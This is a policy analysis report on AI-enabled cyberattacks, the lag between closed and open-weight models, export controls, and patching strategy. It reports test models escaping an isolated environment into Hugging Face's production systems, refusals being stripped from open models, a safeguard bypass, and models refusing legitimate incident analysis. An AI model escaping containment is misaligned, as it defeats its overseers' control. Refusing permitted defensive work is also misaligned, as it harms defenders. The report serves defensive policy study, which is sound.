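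Defenders caused much of the visible disruption. The UK government took 32 services offline, and *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026) describes most of these shutdowns as precautions rather than responses to confirmed break-ins. They still cost money and inconvenienced the public, but that is a different kind of harm from a criminal emptying a database.

Criminals also did serious damage that month by older means. A ransomware group called n0n broke into a company that supplies IT to the shipping industry, then reached more than 40 ports and maritime firms (Cimpanu, 2026, *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies*). Attacking customers through a supplier is an established method that doesn't require AI. At the end of October, hackers may also have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert mentions this case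 but is wary of treating it as evidence, because cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed. Counting every big attack since August as damage from AI would overstate its effect.

### How the two sides moved

On 25 October, in a podcast with Florian Brand titled *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert was already asking whether he had been wrong. Five days later he wrote that he largely stood by his October argument but was "nervous about it".

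His main concession was about the word "fine". He now meant that the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost, but would manage it. He accepted that the word understates the problem for anyone who wasn't expecting turbulence. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He still thought the disruption had so far mainly affected companies that run large digital products, but conceded that this could change.

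In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that no major damage had occurred yet, but thought the world was on "borrowed time". He attributed the lack of major damage to the fact that security testers and other well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important break-ins. Testers had even got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through flaws in other companies' products.

By the end of October, the two writers agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what would come next. Lambert expected people to cope, though not smoothly, and Mowshowitz expected criminals to repeat what the testers had done. Black October partly supports Mowshowitz, because criminals clearly can exploit flaws that researchers find with AI, but it also partly supports Lambert, because an emergency affecting much of the web passed without lasting damage to public infrastructure.

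### What GLM-5.3 could do to Firefox

An experiment by Epoch AI came closer to testing what a criminal could do with an open model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix in its code and users receiving it. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so an attacker can study a fix before users have it.

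The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each Firefox version came out. It built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Once a user visited the attacker's web page, the page could read files on the user's computer and send them to the attacker. These could include saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in. The fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed, and the computing for each version cost about $1,000. No provider's safeguards intervened.

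Anthropic had reported a similar result in September. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3, with less than an hour of human attention over one day, found several unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a page that could read a visitor's files. Together, the two results are strong evidence that GLM-5.3 can do more than perform well on benchmarks.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation, though. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. They say they imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but few such hackers have $100,000 for research. The lower figure would apply to a criminal who got a finished harness from someone else.

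The six successes are also not independent. On the most recent versions, the model had to combine the flaw revealed by the published fix with a separate, undisclosed flaw. The researchers reported the undisclosed flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Attacks on later versions need a replacement for it, so the success rate from September and October may not last. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed.

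An attacker with a working exploit would still have to bring Firefox users to the malicious page, keep the page online, find something valuable among the stolen files and turn it into money. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an exploit that takes one or two days to build works for at most five or six days against users who update promptly. At $1,000 per version, building a new exploit for every update would cost about $52,000 a year, provided the method kept working. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, but buying stolen passwords is much easier.

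Lambert cites the experiment to show how many things must go right for an attacker before a flaw causes harm. He is right, but criminals already have specialists for most of the other steps. Infostealer operators, for instance, know how to draw people to malicious pages and sell the data they steal, but they have lacked a steady supply of new browser exploits.

### Why the visible harm has been limited

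There are four main explanations, and more than one may be true. They matter because they imply very different things about 2027.

Criminals may not have had time to put the models to use. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, several developers published versions with the refusals removed, according to Blanco, so safeguards can't have held anyone back for long. Developing a reliable attack takes longer, and Epoch AI's spending shows how much work that can involve. The delay can end quickly once somebody packages the work, as happened with ARTEX, a program that attackers were using about a month after it came out. But ARTEX automates break-ins by mostly known methods, and no comparable product for writing new browser exploits has come to light.

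**Other bottlenecks in crime.** Most criminals may be limited by something other than the quality of their exploits. Uren argued in June that ordinary hacking no longer needed frontier models. If so, GLM-5.3 gave many criminals little they didn't already have. The n0n case fits this explanation, as does the finding that forum members could build programs with AI but couldn't make money from them. AI may help more with crimes limited by human attention. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects open models to run long romance and investment scams with little supervision. The damage from those scams would appear in fraud statistics rather than in reports of zero-days.

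**Successful defence.** Defenders may have found and fixed enough flaws to limit the damage from the new models. Two facts support this: Anthropic's programme found 10,000 flaws, and security companies found PHP2Shell before any known criminal did. Lambert reads reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign of "the system working". Success still depends on people installing fixes correctly. The Alpine Linux project upgraded GitLab but stayed vulnerable because the flaw was also in Ruby, the language GitLab runs on. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), the project discovered this after an attempted attack and rebuilt the server.

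If this explanation is right, the calm doesn't show that the warnings were exaggerated, because they were meant partly to prompt this work.

The harm may have happened without anyone connecting it to an open model, since private use of these models leaves few traces. In early December, The Record, the news site that published Martin's article, reported attacks that took the insurer Munich Re offline worldwide and led a Paris clinic to cancel nearly 150 operations. The American Bar Association blamed "AI-powered malicious activity" for keeping its website down for ten days. Any of these attackers could have used an open model. A victim's claim that the attacker used AI is weak evidence, though, because an attack sounds less embarrassing if the attacker had advanced technology.

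Poor visibility can explain the lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3, but not the absence of a general breakdown. It can hide the cause of damage much better than the damage itself. A hospital notices when it has to cancel operations, whatever tools the attacker used, though quiet data theft is easier to miss.

| Explanation | What it predicts for 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | A sharp rise in attacks with newly written exploits once somebody sells an easy tool for making them | Such tools circulate for months and losses stay on their earlier trend |
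| Other bottlenecks | Break-ins and scam attempts grow much faster than criminals' income | Ransom payments and thefts grow as fast as break-ins |
| Successful defence | More waves of urgent fixes, with most of the harm at organisations that install them late | Criminals repeatedly break into well-maintained networks through unknown flaws |
| Poor visibility | Seized servers and leaked logs reveal open models behind attacks from autumn 2026 | Detailed records from those attacks show little use of open models |

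Other bottlenecks are currently the explanation with the most direct support, because several kinds of evidence show criminals struggling to profit from AI or doing well without it. But that evidence comes mostly from before August 2026, when no open model could write exploits like GLM-5.3's. It is also weak evidence about groups like Cl0p, which already know how to make money from a zero-day. Adoption lag is the more worrying explanation for these groups, and a few of them could do a great deal of damage even if most criminals never change their methods.

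## Can developers and governments slow the spread?

Developers can keep their own best models away from most criminals for a few months, which gives chosen defenders time to fix flaws before an open-weight model catches up. Slowing open-weight models has been much harder. In 2026 Z.ai held one back for two weeks and Moonshot removed hacking data from another, but each measure probably delayed criminals by no more than about a month. Governments can shut off a closed model almost at once, but they can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

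### Access for chosen defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who may use their models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, whose first members were large technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software, and OpenAI does it through Trusted Access for Cyber. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that both companies make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploits. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that other leading developers have let the US government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

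These programmes are meant to get fixes out before open-weight models arrive. They delay those models only by keeping the closed model's answers from companies that would train on them. Giving a few dozen places to the makers of widely used software helps many people, because one fix to a browser protects everyone who installs it. Other software gets much less help. Commey argues that many independent maintainers cover code, languages and countries that duplicating a single defensive effort would miss.

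The head start on a particular flaw can also end early, even while the model stays restricted. For example, Calif found the PHP2Shell flaws through an OpenAI programme, but they leaked before the official fix came out.

### The June 2026 export order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department restricted both. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then cut off every customer, including American ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey explain that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones. They add that the reported trigger for the restrictions was a way around the models' safeguards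 that exposed their full hacking abilities.

The Commerce Department soon lifted the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter on 26 June let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The German broadcaster DW reports that the department then lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to look actively for security problems and deal with them. Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

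Those 19 days probably hindered criminals very little. In the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September, criminals had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which the order didn't cover. A rule about nationality also doesn't stop a foreign criminal who has bought a stolen American account. The order hurt defenders more, because businesses and government bodies in allied countries had built the models into their work and lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

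The order still has some merit, because switching a model off everywhere is the fastest remedy for a serious hole in its safeguards, and only a closed model allows it. But that supports a temporary suspension, and the user's nationality is irrelevant. The order also received too little review. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

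Woodward and Rogoyski argue against such controls mainly from history. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the rules. They also argue that the possibility of Washington switching off GPS was enough to make Europe, Russia and China pay for their own satellite navigation systems. By the same reasoning, cutting allies off from American models is likely to push them towards Chinese open-weight ones. The French president warned in June that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

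The comparison with encryption is limited because a small team could write encryption software from published papers, but nobody outside Anthropic can rebuild Mythos 5 that way, and its weights have stayed private. Controls on a closed model can therefore work until another model matches it, which takes four to seven months by AISI's measurements.

### Chips and published weights

Export controls might do more by slowing the companies that build the open models. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres, including those in third countries, that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule aims to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they are not allowed to buy, according to the Commerce Department's export-control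 bureau (BIS, 2026).

Computing power matters to these developers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing power used in post-training. But Constantin notes that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is right, the earlier controls did not keep those chips from the company. The new rule took effect too recently to have shown results.

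As Commey points out, no chip rule can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control model weights themselves, but it covered only closed models, and the next administration withdrew it that May. China could forbid its companies to publish models, but its rules for AI services mostly concern what those companies offer the Chinese public. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that British and American government bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards. Neither government has a clear procedure for deciding when to use these restrictions.

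### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. During those two weeks, Axios reports, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai presented the release as "an open shield" for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical.

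The delay seems to have applied only to downloading the model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published before the weights were released, lists subscriptions and prices for using the model through Z.ai's own service. Z.ai could still monitor and ban customers there.

Fourteen days is too short to protect many people. Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw. Even if a partner had found a flaw on the first day and the software's maker had published a fix the same day, most affected organisations would probably still have been vulnerable when the weights came out. The stronger safeguards didn't last either, since other developers published versions without the refusals within days.

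The licence adds hardly any protection. It requires a security review only from companies with a turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model to outside customers, according to *GLM-5.3*, a Chinese news report on the release. A ransomware gang would ignore the licence anyway. Hardware has probably kept more amateurs away than the licence or the delay, because the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to the German article *GLM-5.3*.

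A longer delay would have helped more, but only until a competitor released a similar model. Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 68 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. If Kimi K3.1 Pro writes exploits about as well as GLM-5.3, which nobody has shown directly, Z.ai could have delayed the spread by at most ten more weeks.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried to make the model itself worse at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the fullest account of the attempt, reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising during post-training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in post-training. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

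It then compared versions of the model with and without the removal, on an unpublished test of its own. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a hint, and has to take control of the program within three attempts. Constantin adds the scores of two other open models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% |
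| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. If the test did have 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, and chance alone could easily explain that difference.

If the difference is real, its size can be estimated on CAISI's scale, which is a fairer measure than percentages. Every 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of success by ten. The model's odds of solving a task were 19 to 2 without the removal and 17 to 4 in the released version, a drop of about 140 points. The version without the removal scored about 510 points above Kimi K3, which came out 99 days earlier. By this very rough estimate, the removal undid about 27% of the improvement over Kimi K3, or about 27 days of progress at Moonshot's pace.

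Criminals may not be delayed even 27 days. DeepSeek's model was also open and did about as well on the same test, so they could use it to get the skill the other model had lost. One developer's restraint delays the spread only if that developer is ahead of the others.

### Why the skill survives

Much of the work of writing an exploit is ordinary programming and debugging, which Moonshot left in the training. Training on hacking material adds knowledge of particular techniques and practice at combining these skills. A model that lacks the techniques can still look many of them up or find them by trial and error, which costs little when an agent does it. Moonshot could have reduced the model's hacking ability further by removing programming data as well, but that would have ruined the product it was trying to sell.

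OpenAI saw something similar in biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had trained on about twice as much biological data. The two models then did about equally well on biology tests. This is only weak support, because biology is a different subject and the models differ in other ways.

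Removal may have worked better on skills that Moonshot's test didn't measure. The hint and source code made the flaw much easier to find, and a model without security training might struggle more without them. However, the released version matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so it doesn't seem to have struggled with network attacks.

No outsider had retrained either of Moonshot's versions. Anyone with the weights, money and skill can add security exercises back into the training. The 90.5% is a rough guide to how much they might recover, and further training could take the model past it.

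### Testing for the worst case

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues modified the model as an attacker might. They first trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it to be as good as possible at hacking and at dangerous biology. Developers usually tested whether a model refused such requests, but Wallace and colleagues objected that this measures the model as released, and a determined attacker will change it.

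OpenAI's researchers considered an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They reasoned that if OpenAI couldn't make the model dangerous with its own best training methods, an attacker with fewer resources probably couldn't either. To decide what counted as dangerous, they compared the altered gpt-oss with existing closed and open models, because a release does little harm if it gives attackers little that they don't already have.

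The altered model refused almost nothing and kept its general ability, but it did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level for both hacking and biology. It was slightly better than other open models at some biology tasks. OpenAI published the original model's weights partly because of these results.

The method has held up better than the reassurance drawn from it. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were well below expert hackers and struggled to carry out a complex operation from start to finish, so it was a good sign if an open model was no better than the best closed one. By December 2026 an open model had completed a simulated attack on a company network from the outside, and being no better than Mythos 5 was no longer reassuring.

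Comparing each release with what is already available can also miss large gains that build up in small steps. If ten successive models are each 5% better than the one before, none of them changes much, but the last is 63% better than the starting point. Moonshot's stated principle works in much the same way. The company says it doesn't want open weights to push hacking ability beyond anything that exists, so its limit rises every time a closed developer releases something better. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

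Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's test assumed an attacker with far more money than the amateur who edited his CV on a hacked server, so it was cautious about people like him. But one well-funded seller can do the retraining and rent the result to amateurs.

A good test result also becomes outdated as harnesses improve. A model that was harmless with the tools available at its release may not be harmless a year later, when nobody can withdraw it. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

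Worst-case testing is itself risky, because the developer deliberately builds the most dangerous version of a model and must be able to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models escaped and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models.

### Whom does withholding delay?

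Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* explains that all these measures depend on how long people take to replace a model they can't get. When a developer keeps a model closed, people who want it look for a substitute, such as stolen access or a rival's model. Withholding hurts each group only until it finds one.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers have the means to chase a substitute. Opportunistic ones use whatever is easy to get. The third group is the large number of defenders outside any access programme. Each group finds a substitute at some rate *λ*, so that the average wait is 1/*λ*. If the rate is constant, the chance that the group still has no substitute after a time *t* is

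*e*^(−*λt*).

Multiplying this by *q*, the model's usefulness to the group, gives what the group would gain by time *t* from an immediate open release, and therefore what it loses if the model is withheld. If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, withholding it hurts whichever group is slower to find a substitute more.

Defenders may well be the slower ones, because they won't buy stolen accounts. Suppose a developer has a model that nobody has matched, and looks six months ahead. The average waits are invented:

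| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of still having none after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled gangs | 5 months | 30% |
| Defenders outside the access programme | 20 months | 74% |
| Opportunistic criminals | 40 months | 86% |

Withholding the model takes more than twice as much from these defenders as from the gangs, but it takes even more from the opportunists. The better choice therefore depends on how much good or harm each group would do with the model. Suppose the defenders' use has a value of 1, the gangs' use a harm of 1, and the opportunists' use a harm of 0.1 because they are bad at making money from it. Release then adds 0.74 of protection and 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39 of harm, so release is better. If the opportunists' harm is 0.6 instead, perhaps because agents now do the difficult parts for them, the total harm is 0.82 and withholding is better. Commey also subtracts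 a one-off penalty from open release, because nobody can undo it.

If an access programme already covers 60% of the defensive work, release adds protection only for the remaining 40%, a benefit of 0.30. That is less than 0.39, so withholding is better even if opportunists do no harm. Who gets into Project Glasswing therefore matters as much as how long it lasts.

The result also reverses when defenders find substitutes faster than attackers. In one of Commey's cases, defenders take eight months on average to find one and attackers take five years. After a year of withholding, 82% of attackers still lack a substitute, compared with 22% of defenders. But an attacker who already has a good enough substitute loses nothing. Most of the documented crimes needed no more than Opus 4.5, so for those crimes, restricting a newer model can only deprive defenders.

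### How long should a head start be?

For a head start followed by a public release, Commey works out how likely a defence is to be in place in time. Let *μ* be the rate at which the chosen defenders deploy their protection and *λ* the rate at which attackers find a substitute. As before, *τ* is the time until the public release. The probability that the protection comes first is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

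The first part is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit, and the second accounts for the race being cut short. With Verizon's median of 43 days for the defenders and an average wait of five months for the attackers, Z.ai's two-week delay would give the defenders a 19% chance. A five-month delay would give them 69%, and an indefinite delay would raise that only to 71%, because most attackers would have found an alternative by the five-month mark.

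Faster patching helps much more. If the median patching time fell to about three weeks, a five-month head start would succeed 83% of the time. All of these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if somebody finds the flaw and publishes the fix on the first day, and every organisation eventually installs it.

### How far to trust the model

Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument, not from data. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards were the best policy in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, lasting restriction in 18.3% and open weights with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities. The figure for lasting restriction rose to 32.3% when Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% with a narrower range.

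A more basic problem is that Commey's model assumes the groups find their substitutes independently. In 2026 the most important substitute was another developer's open-weight model, which reached gangs, amateurs and defenders on the same day. If a rival publishes one in month five, the table above no longer applies from that point, and the developer's decision matters only for the time before it. Commey acknowledges that the analysis leaves out such shared events.

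After that day, the advantage goes to whoever gets the new model working first. Commey tests this by adding a delay between the release of the weights and their effective use. Under Commey's starting assumptions, immediate open release is better than giving defenders a head start only if defenders start using the model sooner than sophisticated attackers do. The rapid spread of ARTEX suggests that attackers can adopt new tools quickly.

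### The case for open release

Defenders sometimes need a model that no company can switch off or stop from answering. After the July break-in, Hugging Face first tried models that refused to analyse the attack because the evidence looked like hacking, so it completed the analysis with its own copy of GLM-5.2. The June export order is another reason for defenders to run their own model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one of several precautions for countries without a frontier developer, but warn that China could also stop its companies from publishing new ones.

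Privacy is another reason to run a model in-house. A record of a break-in may contain passwords, customer data and details of unfixed flaws, which a company may not want to send to an AI provider in another country.

Outsiders can also check an open model properly. CAISI and Irregular ran their own copies of Chinese models, so they didn't have to trust the developers' services or ask permission. With a closed model, the public mostly learns what the company publishes and what it lets chosen testers see.

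However, AISI writes that increasingly capable open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder reports. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender must deal with all of them, and that experts in early polling lean towards expecting attackers to have the advantage in the short term. Giving more defenders access to a model helps only once they have used it to fix flaws.

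Safeguards that a skilled person can remove may still be worth having, because they deter people who lack the skill or won't make the effort. In Commey's model, they are worthwhile whenever the misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause defenders. But safeguards help only if they work, and Kimi K3's didn't stop it from attempting exploits and attacks when the British and American institutes tested it, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

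The companies' own arguments deserve some skepticism because each company benefits from the position it takes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models this good at hacking would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but OpenAI sells access to a closed competitor. Z.ai gains customers and influence by releasing its models openly, while any misuse harms other people. Commey points out that a developer can profit from restricting a model even when that protects nobody, and from releasing it even when that does harm.

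Some defenders also can't get the full benefits of openness because they lack the hardware to run large models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3. A small hospital doesn't have that much hardware, so it would have to use a smaller model or rent Kimi K3 from a hosting company and send its data off-site.

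## How should defenders plan around the delay?

Before a downloadable model matches today's best closed models, defenders should install the fixes that the closed models made possible and disconnect the equipment they can't fix. They also need to be able to stop an intruder who gets in anyway, because AI can now turn a published fix into an exploit faster than most organisations install it.

### From a lag to a planning window

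AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the most capable closed models. Most organisations don't have that access and benefit only indirectly. For example, a software maker in an access programme can find a flaw in its own product and publish a fix, but its customers benefit from the lag only if they install the fix before open models catch up.

The time that owners have for a given flaw is roughly

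*W* = *L* + *A* − *F*,

where *L* is the release lag, *A* is the adoption lag and *F* is the time from the closed model's release to the publication of the fix. If the release lag is five months, criminals need one more month to put the open model to use, and the fix takes two months to appear, owners have four months to install it. For criminals who can misuse the closed model itself, *L* is zero. With the other numbers unchanged, *W* would be minus one month, so attacks could start a month before there was anything to install.

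The British government has used the delay to check its own systems. The UK Government describes weekly hackathons in which its teams used frontier models to scan the government's public code for unknown flaws. Public code is a sensible place to start, because anyone with a downloadable model can scan it too. A separate effort, Project DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot and grew to cover live government systems. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical, though finding flaws protects systems only once they are repaired.

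### How many systems are still open when the lag ends?

If half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the fix every *h* months, the share still open after *t* months is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

If *h* is two months, 25% of systems are still open after four months, 9% after seven and 3% after ten. AISI's 2026 range for the lag is four to seven months, and the top of its 2025 range is ten months.

Faster patching helps more than a longer lag. Stretching the lag from four months to seven would cut the open share from 25% to 9%. Keeping the lag at four months but halving *h* to one month would cut it to 6%.

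The two-month figure is an assumption, and real patching speeds vary enormously. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, use Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organisations, as an example of fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the enrolled devices, which corresponds to halving the remainder about every two days. Verizon's median of 43 days, for flaws that attackers already use, is probably closer to ordinary practice. The table compares the two-month assumption with Verizon's median and with an invented mixture of well-kept and neglected systems:

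| Assumption | Open after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the remainder fixed every two months | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| Half the remainder fixed every 43 days | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% of systems halve every month, 20% halve every year | 21% | 14% | 11% |

The second row is almost certainly too optimistic, because Verizon's median presumably leaves out the many flaws that organisations never fully fixed.

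The formula goes wrong because it gives every open system the same chance of getting the fix next month. In practice, well-run systems get it first, so neglected ones make up a growing share of those still open. Compared with the two-month assumption, the third row has fewer systems open after four months but almost four times as many after ten. By then, 99% of the open systems belong to the neglected fifth.

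A machine may be neglected because its owner has forgotten it exists or because the person who understood it has left. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets, which often have fixed maintenance periods, can't easily be stopped, or depend on the manufacturer for new software. If the manufacturer has ended support, no fix will come and the open share stays at 100%. A longer lag then helps the owner only by giving them more time to replace or disconnect the device.

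A small percentage can also be a lot of targets. If there are 100,000 firewalls of some type, 3% is 3,000, and an attacker can scan the internet for exactly those.

### How a published fix helps attackers

Comparing a program before and after a fix often reveals the flaw. Skilled people used to need weeks to work out an exploit from that comparison, which gave owners time to update. The WannaCry ransomware outbreak spread worldwide in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used. A 2020 analysis that Xiao and colleagues cite found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

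Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much AI shortens the time needed to turn a security fix into a working exploit. They gave several models 18 recent security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built exploits for two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each. The fixes had been visible in Firefox's public code for a median of 19 days before users received them. For one flaw, the exploit would have been ready about 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox came out.

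Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, which should be a harder target because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed one. At Autopatch's usual pace, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight before any managed device received the update.

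These exploits fall short of a real attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine by itself, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has some access to the machine. Anthropic also switched off the models' safeguards and gave the models fixes it knew were related to security, whereas an attacker watching a public project has to pick those out from the routine changes.

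But the ability has already spread. In Epoch AI's experiment that autumn, the downloadable model GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the full Firefox browser.

Software makers can shorten the time between making a fix public and delivering it to users. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly. Hiding fixes wouldn't solve the problem, since attackers can find many of the same flaws with their own models and owners would have nothing to install. Xiao and colleagues would also like makers to reduce the number of flaws by rewriting important components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors and by adding protections that block whole classes of exploit.

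Owners should be more careful about postponing fixes that look unimportant. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category. Triggering a flaw may only crash the machine, so Microsoft could still be right about many of them, but it based its ratings on what human researchers could do.

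### What governments advise

Official advice became more urgent during 2026, although most of the recommended measures are old. In an open letter to business leaders in April, the British government recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against any others, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. The steps include Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and Early Warning, a free service from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

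The NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, organisations should start with the equipment at the edge of the network, which outsiders can reach, and then work inwards. They should also switch on automatic updates, preferably ones that don't require a restart.

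On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned business leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that frontier models will transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* lists faster patching, stronger access controls and readiness for incidents among the measures. Technicians can do little of this without a budget, which may be why the agencies wrote to leaders.

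The NCSC published its most specific advice on 1 December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI had just announced that two OpenAI models could break into Zero Energy, its best-secured simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027 and considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

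The NCSC sets three priorities. The first is to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to patch the rest within hours rather than days. The second covers old systems that the owner can't scan, patch or monitor. The owner should replace or remove any that face the internet, and until then assume that someone has already broken in. The third is to strengthen everything else with better logins, tested backups and rehearsals for an attack.

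"During 2027" is too loose a deadline, because at the current lag such a model could arrive between April and July. An organisation that schedules its most important work for the end of the year could easily be too late. Even if the forecast is wrong, the work is still worth doing, because criminals already get in through unpatched equipment and stolen passwords.

### Why patching within hours is difficult

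The number of fixes is growing quickly. Martin reports the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers run, received more than a thousand fixes in one month. These figures overstate the work for owners, who can install hundreds of fixes in one update. But owners still have to test updates for every product they use, and test again whenever another urgent update arrives.

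Even a small shortage of staff creates a growing backlog. Suppose a team can test and install 40 updates a month, but 50 arrive. After a year, it will have 120 updates waiting, which is three months' work. The organisation could hire more people, automate some of the testing, or get rid of a fifth of the products that need updating. Removing products also gives attackers fewer targets, which is one reason the NCSC puts reducing exposure first.

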